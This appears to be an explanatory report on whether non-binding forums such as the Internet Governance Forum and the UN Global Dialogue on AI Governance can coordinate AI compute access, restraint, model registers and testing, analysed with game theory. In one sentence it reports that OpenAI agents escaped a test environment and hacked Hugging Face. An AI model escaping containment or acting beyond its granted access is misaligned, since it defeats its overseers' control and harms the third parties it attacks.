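# Non-Binding Multistakeholder Forums and the Governance of AI Compute

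## What is to be shared, and when agreement without enforcement can hold

A multistakeholder forum is a body in which governments, companies, technical experts and civil society all take part in their own right. Several such bodies help run the internet, and in recent years governments and companies have met in similar settings to discuss artificial intelligence. Most of these forums are non-binding, which means their agreements create no legal duty. Some people now propose that forums of this kind coordinate AI compute, meaning the chips, data centres and machine time used to train and run AI models. Under these proposals, the forums would also coordinate lists of powerful models and facilities for testing them.

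Suppose a forum asks each of a dozen companies and states to lend some computing time to researchers in countries that have little, to report a set of facts about every large model it trains, and to let an outside institute test its newest model some weeks before release. All twelve agree, but one then lends nothing, files a page of generalities, and releases its model without the outside test. The forum can do little more than complain in public. Whether the other eleven keep to the agreement depends on what the twelfth gained, how soon they find out, and what they or anyone else can do about it.

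### Who holds AI compute

Analysts usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia sells. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the stock sold worldwide by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million units, some of them not yet installed. Stanford University's AI research institute, Stanford HAI (2026), puts world capacity at 17.1 million.

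Most AI compute is in the United States. Using customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* attributes 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* puts their combined share at 90 per cent, but it seems to count compute by whose technology it is rather than where the machines are, so the figures need not conflict.

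Ownership is about as lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent. That last figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

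The owners of AI compute are often not its users. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the total, though it calls these estimates tentative. A forum seeking spare compute would therefore have to approach the cloud companies first, while one seeking fewer giant training runs would have to persuade either the developers or the cloud companies that rent to them.

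### What a forum might ask for

People use "sharing compute" for two different requests. Compute access means providing machine time or hardware to those who lack it. Compute restraint means forgoing, slowing or capping large training runs. Restraint is a much bigger request, because a company that agrees to it may fall behind its competitors, while a company that grants access gives up the rent on some machines.

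At the June 2025 Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio said that Brazil had 0.2 per cent of the world's computing power. He proposed a "Gavi for AI", named after the alliance that pools money to buy vaccines. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI thought unequal access was only part of the problem, because "everyone needs more" (Digital Watch, *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, 2025). Scarcity makes a promise to share computing power more tempting to break, because the lender gives up more by keeping it. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent that year.

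Defection means taking the benefit of an arrangement without doing one's part, or leaving when that is to one's advantage. In an access scheme, it would mostly be undramatic. A company might announce a million chip-hours and then deliver them on old hardware, at night, or as credits that work only on its own cloud. A recipient can also defect by reselling the hours. The company usually stands to gain most from defecting, since it keeps the goodwill and the rent from the capacity it held back. The researchers who lose out can hardly retaliate, because they have little that the company wants.

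Under an agreement on compute restraint, a developer defects by continuing to train while the others wait. It can do so openly or split one run into several that each fall below the cap. The defector gains a lead in capability and perhaps in revenue, while everyone, including the defector, bears the added danger. Whether the agreement can hold without enforcement depends heavily on how much weight a potential defector gives to its own share of that danger.

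A model register is a list of AI models with specified facts about each, such as the compute used to train it. Developers file these facts with the body that keeps the register, which takes little effort. A developer defects by filing late or vaguely, or by leaving out a model it uses only in-house. It thereby gains some secrecy while still reading its rivals' entries.

An evaluation facility is an institute or shared environment where testers examine models for capabilities and risks, especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A developer might submit a weaker version than the one it plans to sell, or grant access too late for any finding to delay the release, and still mention the testing in its publicity. It would save some weeks and gain a reputation for care. This would harm both the public and honest developers, whose own test results would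 be less credible.

### Who decides in such forums

The older term "multilateral" refers to coordination among three or more states under common principles. The distinction between "multilateral" and "multistakeholder" is less clear in AI, where companies and civil society groups now take part in most forums. But *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states still have the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating texts and carrying them out. These texts are mostly soft law, meaning declarations and codes without legal force. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages internet domain names, is a purer example of multistakeholder governance. Its board answers to "the stakeholders of the internet", a phrase quoted in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025). That paper also warns that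 AI involves far more public policy than domain names do, and so needs more policymakers involved.

The best-known AI forum is a series of summits. Britain convened the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The second met in Seoul in May 2024, the third in Paris in February 2025 as the AI Action Summit, and the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit. As the titles changed, the agenda widened from catastrophic risk to include investment, access and development. Companies and civil society groups attended, but governments signed the closing declarations, so the series is partly multilateral and partly multistakeholder. It has no power over participants, but Kerry and colleagues trace a network of government safety institutes to the Bletchley meeting.

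A non-binding promise can still have consequences. A legislature may copy it into law, or a large customer may refuse to buy from companies that break it. An outside lever is a power like these, held by someone other than the forum, that puts those who ignore the forum at a disadvantage. Judging whether a promise has worked requires measuring conformance, the extent to which a member does what it promised. Attendance and signatures are much easier to count, but they are poor substitutes.

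### Two games

Game theory offers two simple models of the choice each party faces, and they lead to nearly opposite conclusions about whether talking helps. The table shows what one party receives in each outcome.

| | Both cooperate | I defect alone | Both defect | I cooperate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Assurance game | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first case is a prisoner's dilemma in which two developers have promised each other restraint. If one keeps the promise, the other gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If one breaks the promise, the other gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Each developer therefore does better by breaking the promise whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. In a single round, talk alone does not change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points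 out that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, so even perfect information about the other side's intentions would not help.

Repetition can rescue the promise. Suppose the same two parties meet round after round, and each will cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever. Write d for the discount factor, the weight that a party puts on the next round compared with this one. Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − d). A party that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when

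d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

That assumes that the other side notices at once. If it notices only after k rounds, the defector collects 5 in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ 0.5, or d ≥ 0.5^(1/k). The threshold is 0.71 for k = 2, 0.84 for k = 4, and 0.92 for k = 8. With quarterly rounds, a developer whose d is 0.8 would keep an agreement if breaches were detected within a quarter, but break it if detection took a year. The factor d reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round, so a developer who thinks that the race will soon be over has a low d however patient it is.

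Above the threshold cooperation can hold, but two parties who each expect the other to defect will still both defect. Suppose d is again 0.8 and each party chooses one of two plans for the whole future, conditional cooperation or constant defection. Two conditional cooperators get 15 each. A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 9, and the cooperator gets 4. Two constant defectors get 5 each. Each party now does best by choosing the same plan as the other, which is the structure of the assurance game. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes this point about repeated play, calling the game a Stag Hunt, and adds that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a Stag Hunt.

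In the one-round assurance game, a party that defects while the other cooperates gets 2, whereas cooperating would have given it 3. Each party therefore prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so. A party that believes the other will cooperate with probability p expects 3p from cooperating and 2p + (1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating is the better choice when p is above 0.5. A forum can be enough to bring about cooperation even if all it does is raise each party's trust above that point.

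Agreement is harder to sustain with more parties. If restraint works only when all six developers keep to it, each must believe that the other five will, which requires about 87% confidence in each one if it judges them separately. The economist Robert Aumann also argued in 1990 that promises in such games may carry no information. A party that means to defect gets 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if it doesn't, so it too has a reason to promise cooperation. Talk raises p only if something backs it, such as a habit of keeping one's word or a way for others to check.

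### Which game the parties are in

The prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of compute access because the lender and the borrower are in unequal positions. For many developers, registers and testing probably resemble the assurance game, since the duties are light. The dispute is over which game describes restraint.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to race whatever the other does. It rejects that case, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that even a state that expected to win should prefer mutual restraint, which makes the contest a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. The same paper doubts that any realistic commitment could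 change the payoffs for states that believe their survival is at stake. If so, a forum cannot turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma and can only help parties who already fear the race.

Deadlock is a worse possibility than either game. In Deadlock, both players do better when both are reckless than when both are safe, so they have nothing to agree on. Each round in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure. A player gets 2.4 for playing unsafe alone, 2 when both play unsafe, 1 when both play safe and 0.6 for playing safe alone. The dilemma appears only when risk accumulates. Over the whole race, two always-safe players expect 59 each, and two always-unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual safety is better once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent.

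*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to top speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed the level of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium (a pattern that neither firm gains by leaving) is racing. When it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the firms hold back so that safety can keep up. At intermediate levels both are possible, and a forum might help the firms settle on pacing. Faster safety progress and more patient firms favour pacing, but safety progress slower than the top development speed never eliminates racing altogether. These results assume that the firms see each other's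 progress perfectly. If each firm can hide its capabilities until it deploys them, pacing is harder to sustain, and harder still as the lag grows, which matches the result from the simple formula with k.

Real parties disagree about the danger, and one sceptic can be enough to make an agreement fail. If a sceptical developer has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a worried one has the assurance payoffs, the sceptic defects whatever the other does. The worried developer knows this, so it defects too, because defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0.

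### What a forum can supply without force

The simplest thing a forum can supply is a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Developers who are all willing to report facts about their models still need a common form, and those willing to stop at a cap need to agree on the number. Nobody can identify a breach without an agreed standard that defines one.

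Sharing information does more to support cooperation. A forum that collects and compares reports shortens the lag k, so cooperation requires less patience, and it gives participants a basis for trust.

Reputation changes the payoffs. If customers, staff or officials think less of a company that breaks a public promise, and the company values that loss at 3, then its payoff from defecting alone falls from 5 to 2, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. But this loss falls on a company that defects alone, and no defector stands out once half the members have broken their promises.

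Exclusion is the strongest of these tools and the hardest to apply. If members receive an extra benefit b in each round, such as access to one another's test results, and a defector loses it as soon as the others notice, the threshold for d drops from 0.5 to 2/(4 + b). A benefit worth 4 would lower it to 0.25. But members must be able to withhold the benefit, as they can with loans of machine time or access to the register. Compute restraint would mainly produce a safer world, and members cannot exclude a defector from that.

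In theory, voluntary forums attract parties that mean to shirk more readily than parties that mean to cooperate. If each party can stay out of the prisoner's dilemma and take a guaranteed payoff of 2, one that means to cooperate should join only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate, while one that means to shirk needs a likelihood of only one in four. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in experiments by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes, people who could opt out earned more on average than people who had to play, apparently because cooperators expect others to resemble them and so are more willing to join.

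Agreement without enforcement is also more likely to hold among a small number of parties, because each party's contribution is more likely to be decisive. When a common benefit appears only if enough parties contribute, a party whose share would make the difference loses by withholding it. Google would be in this position if a shared pool of machine time could not work without it, whereas a small university could withhold its share without stopping the pool from working.

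The best evidence that groups can police themselves comes from farming and forestry. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for centuries. At Törbel in the Swiss Alps a villager could send to the summer pasture only as many cows as he could feed through the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half of the fine. In some Japanese villages patrols demanded cash or sake from people they caught breaking the rules. The arrangements that lasted had clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions, and users had a say in changing those rules. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties began small and rose with repeated or serious offences. Users could settle disputes at little expense, and outside authorities respected their right to organise. Larger systems nested small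 units inside bigger ones.

Starting with small penalties makes sense because some lapses are mistakes, and permanent retaliation, which the threshold of 0.5 assumes, destroys the whole arrangement over one lapse. A light fine shows the offender that somebody is watching and leaves the arrangement in place. But leniency raises the threshold. If the parties in the prisoner's dilemma punish a defection for only two rounds and then forgive it, d must be at least 0.62, and one round of punishment never suffices. Mild penalties therefore depend on good monitoring and on the prospect of harsher ones for those who persist.

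Ostrom also studied the question in laboratory experiments. In 1992, she, James Walker and Roy Gardner reported that players drawing on a common pool did much better once they could talk, even though talking did not change the payoffs. Groups that talked and also chose their own system of fines did better still. The claim that talk changes nothing in a single round is therefore too strong for people, though it may be closer to the truth for companies with shareholders, or for states.

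The villagers Ostrom studied had no outside enforcer but enforced their rules themselves, so her work is not evidence that forums without any penalties can succeed. The villagers also lived beside the resource and one another for generations. Developers of frontier models are few, which helps, but they are rivals and do much of their work in private.

Four questions follow for any forum that asks its members to give something up.

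1. What does a member gain by defecting? A vague entry in a register saves a little trouble. Breaking a training cap might win a market.
2. Do the others see it, and how soon? Large data centres are hard to hide, but what runs inside them is much less visible.
3. Can the others shut a defector out of something it wants?
4. What outside lever exists? It might be a law, a contract, a buyer's terms or control of a supply. For AI compute the supply is narrow, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes, and governments already restrict where some of those chips may go.

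## The Internet Governance Forum and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance are United Nations forums that impose no obligations on participants. The IGF has met every year since 2006, and the Global Dialogue first met in July 2026. Participants discuss policy but make no commitments, so they can defect only by staying away or by letting others pay for the meeting. Such forums can still spread information, establish a common vocabulary and build some trust. The IGF has had twenty years to do this, long enough to assess how much its work has affected anything outside its meetings.

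### A bargain over who runs the internet

In the early 2000s ICANN managed domain names under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The department had to approve every change to the root zone, the master list of endings such as .com and .fr. Other governments disliked a system in which one state could, in principle, delete another's domain. At the first phase of the World Summit on the Information Society, in Geneva in December 2003, Brazil, China and many developing countries pressed for an intergovernmental body to take over. The summit could not agree and asked the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, to set up a working group. Its forty members reported in July 2005. They could not settle on one model of oversight, so they offered four, and they proposed a new forum for discussion.

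Positions hardened before the second half of the summit, in Tunis that November. In June the United States announced that it would keep its role in approving changes to the root. In September the European Union, until then fairly close to the American position, backed a new arrangement that would have given governments a say. Negotiators reached a deal on the eve of the summit that left ICANN and its contract with the US government unchanged. Governments also promised one another a vague process of "enhanced cooperation", and the UN agreed to convene the forum.

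The summit's closing text, the Tunis Agenda for the Information Society, sets out the forum's mandate in paragraph 72. The IGF is a place for "multi-stakeholder policy dialogue", and its tasks include identifying emerging issues and, "where appropriate", making recommendations. Paragraph 77 records the concession that the forum "would have no oversight function" and would be "a neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process", with no part in the internet's day-to-day technical operations.

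The governments that had wanted oversight got an annual forum where they could ask for it, and the United States gave up nothing it valued. The IGF would probably not have been created if the draft had given it more power.

### How the IGF works

The UN Secretary-General appoints an advisory group of about forty people from governments, companies, civil society and technical bodies. The group chooses the themes for the Internet Governance Forum's annual meeting and selects sessions from hundreds of public proposals. Anyone may register and attend for free. A student can question a minister from the floor, but the minister has no obligation to give a substantive answer. Well over a thousand people came to the first meeting, in Athens in 2006, and more than 9,000 took part in the 2023 meeting in Kyoto, including those online. Session organisers write summaries of the discussions, but participants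 do not negotiate or vote on a closing text.

Between meetings, policy networks write reports on subjects such as internet fragmentation and artificial intelligence, and anyone with enough partners can start a "dynamic coalition" on a topic they choose. More than 150 national and regional forums follow the same open model but run independently of the global forum. In 2022 the Secretary-General added a leadership panel of senior figures to carry the forum's messages to bodies that do make decisions.

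The host government bears most of the cost of each annual IGF meeting. A small secretariat depends on a trust fund, which receives voluntary contributions from some governments, ICANN and a few companies. Most participants pay nothing, so a few contributors fund a forum that the rest use for free. The IGF has survived partly because it is cheap to run, and partly because many of its regular donors preferred an open forum without powers to the intergovernmental body that others had proposed in 2005.

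### What the IGF has to show

Supporters often credit the IGF with helping to spread internet exchange points, where local networks exchange traffic directly, so that an email between two people in Nairobi doesn't have to travel through Europe. Engineers explained the benefits to officials at successive forums, and more countries built exchanges. Most of the evidence that the forums contributed comes from the recollections of people who were there. Kenya's exchange was running before the IGF first met, and the Internet Society and the African Union ran much of the training elsewhere in Africa. The IGF may well have sped up the spread of exchanges, but there is no good measure of how much.

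The link between forum discussions and a written text is easier to trace in the case of Stefano Rodotà, an Italian jurist who campaigned for an internet bill of rights at early IGF meetings. In 2014 he became chair of an Italian parliamentary committee on the subject, which produced a Declaration of Internet Rights a year later. Meanwhile, one of the IGF's dynamic coalitions had written its own charter. But Rodotà held these views before the forum existed, and neither document has legal force.

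The national forums are the IGF's most visible product. They show that the format appeals to people in very different countries, and in some places they give civil society a rare chance to question a regulator in public. But the number of forums does not show whether any regulator acted differently afterward.

Jeremy Malcolm argued in *Multi-Stakeholder Governance and the Internet Governance Forum* (2008) that the IGF was neglecting part of its mandate, because paragraph 72 allowed it to make recommendations but it had no procedure for agreeing on any. In 2012, a UN working group asked for more tangible outputs. The forum responded with better reports and more work between meetings, but it still did not negotiate recommendations.

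The IGF has also never tried to allocate a resource, set a technical standard, judge a complaint or measure conformance. States have noticed that attendance carries no obligations. American officials attended every meeting during the years of mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Ethiopia hosted the forum in 2022, weeks after a truce in Tigray, a region that had been without internet for most of the previous two years. The IGF had no rule to apply or penalty to threaten in either case.

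The forum's treatment of AI compute has been similar. Digital Watch reports that speakers at the June 2025 workshop on a "Gavi for AI" discussed coordinated purchasing and whether remote access could substitute for local machines. The IGF gave the proposal an audience, but it had no budget to fund it and no way of asking a cloud company for an answer.

### Calls for firmer results

The Snowden disclosures led to the best test of whether an open forum can agree on a text. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose communications the United States had reportedly monitored, called a separate meeting instead of taking her complaint to the IGF. The meeting, NETmundial, was held in São Paulo in April 2014. Participants from nearly a hundred countries worked from a draft that the organisers had based on public submissions. Governments, companies, civil society and technical experts queued at separate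 microphones and had the same short time to speak.

After two days they had a statement of principles and a roadmap. Although the outcome was non-binding, Russia and Cuba rejected it and India reserved its position. Civil society groups complained that the final version had softened the language on surveillance, the subject that had prompted the meeting, and had left net neutrality for later discussion. So an open meeting can produce a text quickly if the organisers set out to write one, but the parties with the most to lose will weaken the parts aimed at them.

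The roadmap also called for a stronger IGF, with better outcomes, more stable funding and a mandate longer than five years. The UN General Assembly extended the mandate by ten years in 2015, but funding and outcomes improved much more slowly.

The second NETmundial meeting, held in São Paulo in 2024, ten years after the first, produced the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, a set of thirteen principles and twelve steps for running a process in which different groups take part. Under the guidelines, organisers should, for example, allow for differences in power among participants and explain how comments affected the result. Such explanations address a real grievance, since people who travel across the world to give their views often never learn whether anyone used them. The guidelines do not cover how to deal with a participant who agrees to an outcome and then disregards it.

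The UN reviewed the IGF's mandate again in 2025, as part of its assessment of the twenty years since Tunis. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the General Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December. The outcome made the IGF a permanent UN forum and called for a more stable footing, but gave it no new power over participants. A few hostile governments can no longer block the forum's next renewal. Dissatisfied members also lost their one recurring opportunity to threaten to let it lapse unless it changed.

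### Resolution 79/325 and the first session in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a similar design but a different origin. UN members committed to it in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. No state had to surrender or defend an existing system of control, as the United States had to in 2005, and the resolution passed by consensus.

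The Global Dialogue's stated purpose is modest. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its mandate "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", with the aim of supporting development and closing digital divides. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists building capacity in high-performance computing in developing countries among the topics. Two ambassadors chair each cycle and publish a summary in their own names, so governments don't have to negotiate every line. Four UN offices, including the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, share the secretariat.

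The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members serve in a personal capacity. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to a UN press release carried by EIN Presswire (*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. In their preliminary report, published days before the Geneva session, they warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may find it too late to act. They made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

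The panel is the part of the arrangement most likely to help parties cooperate, because it gives them all the same information. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the panel published an account of how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Governments with no AI experts of their own could read it. But the panel cannot inspect a data centre or demand a company's records, so on matters that developers keep private, it depends on what they choose to disclose.

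The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Accounts of its size differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts the figure at more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN members took part, but although all were invited, apparently not all attended. By any of these counts, the meeting drew far broader participation than the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park.

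Six months of consultation beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. This makes sense because most governments have little AI compute and no frontier developer to regulate. They would benefit from capacity-building, whereas safety measures would fall mainly on companies in a few other countries. A forum in which every state has an equal voice will therefore favour compute access over compute restraint, even if many of its participants fear the technology.

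The submissions are a poor guide to general opinion, because people who expect nothing from a UN process seldom write to it. More than 500 submissions asked for the Dialogue to continue, but people who chose to take part were likely to want that. The submissions do show who was heard. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that over half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. Both are critics of the Dialogue, which makes the credit they give it for this participation more persuasive.

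Governments disagreed on basic matters. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. The blog EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. The theme that recurred across these divisions was access to the technology, which the blog described as the most likely to lead to commitments.

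The United States took part without much enthusiasm. Aneja and Gupta describe it as absent or peripheral, but Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke. She stressed adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Her superior, Michael Kratsios, set out the American position more bluntly at a Security Council meeting on frontier AI in September. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite side at the same meeting.

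### What Geneva produced on computing power

The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN's abstract of it lists four areas of "emerging convergence". One is the divides in computing power, connectivity, data and skills. The co-chairs say these divides affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. They call sustained investment and access to technology essential, and add that countries also need capacity. The other areas are AI's promise and its wide-ranging implications, human rights with special attention to children, and the need for international cooperation.

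This diagnosis is sound. The scientific panel's report attributes roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15 per cent to China, which is close to Epoch AI's estimates for chips delivered. According to the UN's transcript, one speaker in Geneva added that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", because whoever holds the computing power also decides which risks to measure and which languages to test.

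The abstract provides little basis for sharing compute because it names no lender, quantity or deadline. Its four areas of convergence do not cover caps on training runs, a model register or shared testing. The groups present mostly asked one another to act. Developing countries wanted access. In AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), business associations called on governments to expand access to data and compute. A development bank official suggested blended finance, in which public funders take on part of the risk to attract private investors. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for guaranteed access for developing countries and for data centres to run entirely on renewable energy by 2030. Each proposal needs someone with hardware or money to accept a cost, and the Dialogue has no procedure for finding out who would.

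Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) sees more promise in a "Dialogue of Dialogues", an idea from the session that would link existing initiatives and let smaller coalitions go ahead, including groups of countries that pool computing resources. Costa Rica suggested a minimum of common practice by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Such a standard would work almost purely as a focal point, and it could spread without enforcement because nobody loses much by using the same terms as everyone else. Chatham House accepts that the approach cannot constrain the United States or China.

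### Rival bodies and the road to New York

States that dislike one forum can take an issue to another, which political scientists call forum-shopping. The choice of forums for AI widened considerably in 2026.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and held a signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Twenty-nine countries signed that day, and by 12 August China's foreign minister spoke of 38 founding states. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original signatories, and Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* confirms that none is on the longer list.

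WAICO has already held a first summit in Beijing, although its legal position is still unsettled. Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council for the BRICS group of states, reports that many founders had not completed ratification. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but attaches the same date to the Russian decree approving it, so the date may apply only to Russia. *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, in Tehran Times, reports that Iran's delegation used the summit to call for fair and affordable access to computing power.

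Each member has one vote on WAICO's council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Sytnik notes that the agreement doesn't cap a single donor's contributions or require a public record of them. A host that provides most of the funding could therefore have far more influence than its one vote suggests. WAICO is also less of a multistakeholder forum than the Dialogue, because only states sit on the council.

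The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. Its founding declaration is non-binding. Ten more partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU itself, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The State Department then offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for work such as speeding up semiconductor shipments.

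Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American coalition, in June and later became a founder of WAICO, the Chinese organisation, whose rules allow membership in both. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that countries in WAICO may lose their place in Pax Silica. The draft is not yet a procedure, and her account comes from a Russian opinion article, so it should be treated with some caution. If her account is accurate, it suggests that what a body can withhold from its members matters more than whether its texts are binding. Pax Silica's members want a favoured place in the supply chain for advanced chips, which the United States can withhold. The UN has no chips to withhold, so anyone it excluded would lose only a seat at a meeting.

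In late September, the two great powers also announced a bilateral dialogue on AI, with a channel for reporting incidents. They chose to talk directly about a matter on which each mainly needs assurance about the other.

Preparations for the next Global Dialogue have nonetheless begun. On 16 October the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, Cha Ji-hoon and Mutryce Agatha Williams, to co-chair the session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, the Center on International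 Cooperation reports in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

López and Tammsaar could record a convergence based on their own observation, but their successors need governments to accept the wording, which will let any state that objects to global governance dispute individual words. The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting where participants pointed out that the scientific panel has a three-year term, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. A new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue alone, because the General Assembly created it, but could give it less attention.

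### What critics and defenders can each show

Before the Geneva session, Bąk, Sarin and Mak sensibly proposed judging the Dialogue by its follow-through (*The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, 2026). They asked for a short list of workstreams, named people responsible for each, a reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. The first session did well at collecting outside views, but participants made no promises that a reporting cycle could track.

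The main objection, made by Aneja and Gupta, is that the UN can bring people together and lend weight to their concerns but lacks the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments or hold powerful actors to account. The IGF's history supports this objection. Governments continued surveillance and internet shutdowns while attending the forum, and one government that was angry enough to want a text set up a separate forum to produce it.

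The criticism that powerful participants attend and then ignore the result fits the Global Dialogue less well than it seems to, because nobody had made a request that the United States could ignore. Geneva shows a subtler problem, in which the organisers keep everyone taking part by leaving out whatever the most powerful participants would refuse. EJIL: Talk! found very little in the national statements about a forum to deal with AI as a risk to peace or security. Aneja and Gupta also note that military use and domestic surveillance were largely missing.

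Defenders reply that this restraint brings states together. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the UN's advantage lies in its universality and legitimacy, but concedes that universality also pulls discussion towards the lowest common denominator. The defenders' best historical evidence is a conference that the International Telecommunication Union held in Dubai in December 2012 to revise a binding treaty. States disagreed over whether the treaty should cover the internet. Eighty-nine signed it, and 55 others, including the United States and Britain, did not. The IGF had met in Baku a month earlier with both sides present, and it continued to meet afterwards.

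Binding text seems to discourage governments from signing more than from attending, which is a narrower claim than defenders usually make. The Americans and the British went to Dubai but refused to sign the treaty. WAICO is consistent with this, since it rests on a formal agreement and has no Western founders, though rivalry with China would probably have kept Western governments out of a looser body too.

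The claim that shared understanding must come before rules is harder to test. NETmundial's participants agreed on a text in two days, and many of them had been meeting at the IGF for eight years. Those meetings may have made the agreement possible, but it is equally possible that the shock of the Snowden disclosures would have been enough. Defenders can point out that 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Attention rose, but much else happened in AI during those four years, and the Dialogue had met only once.

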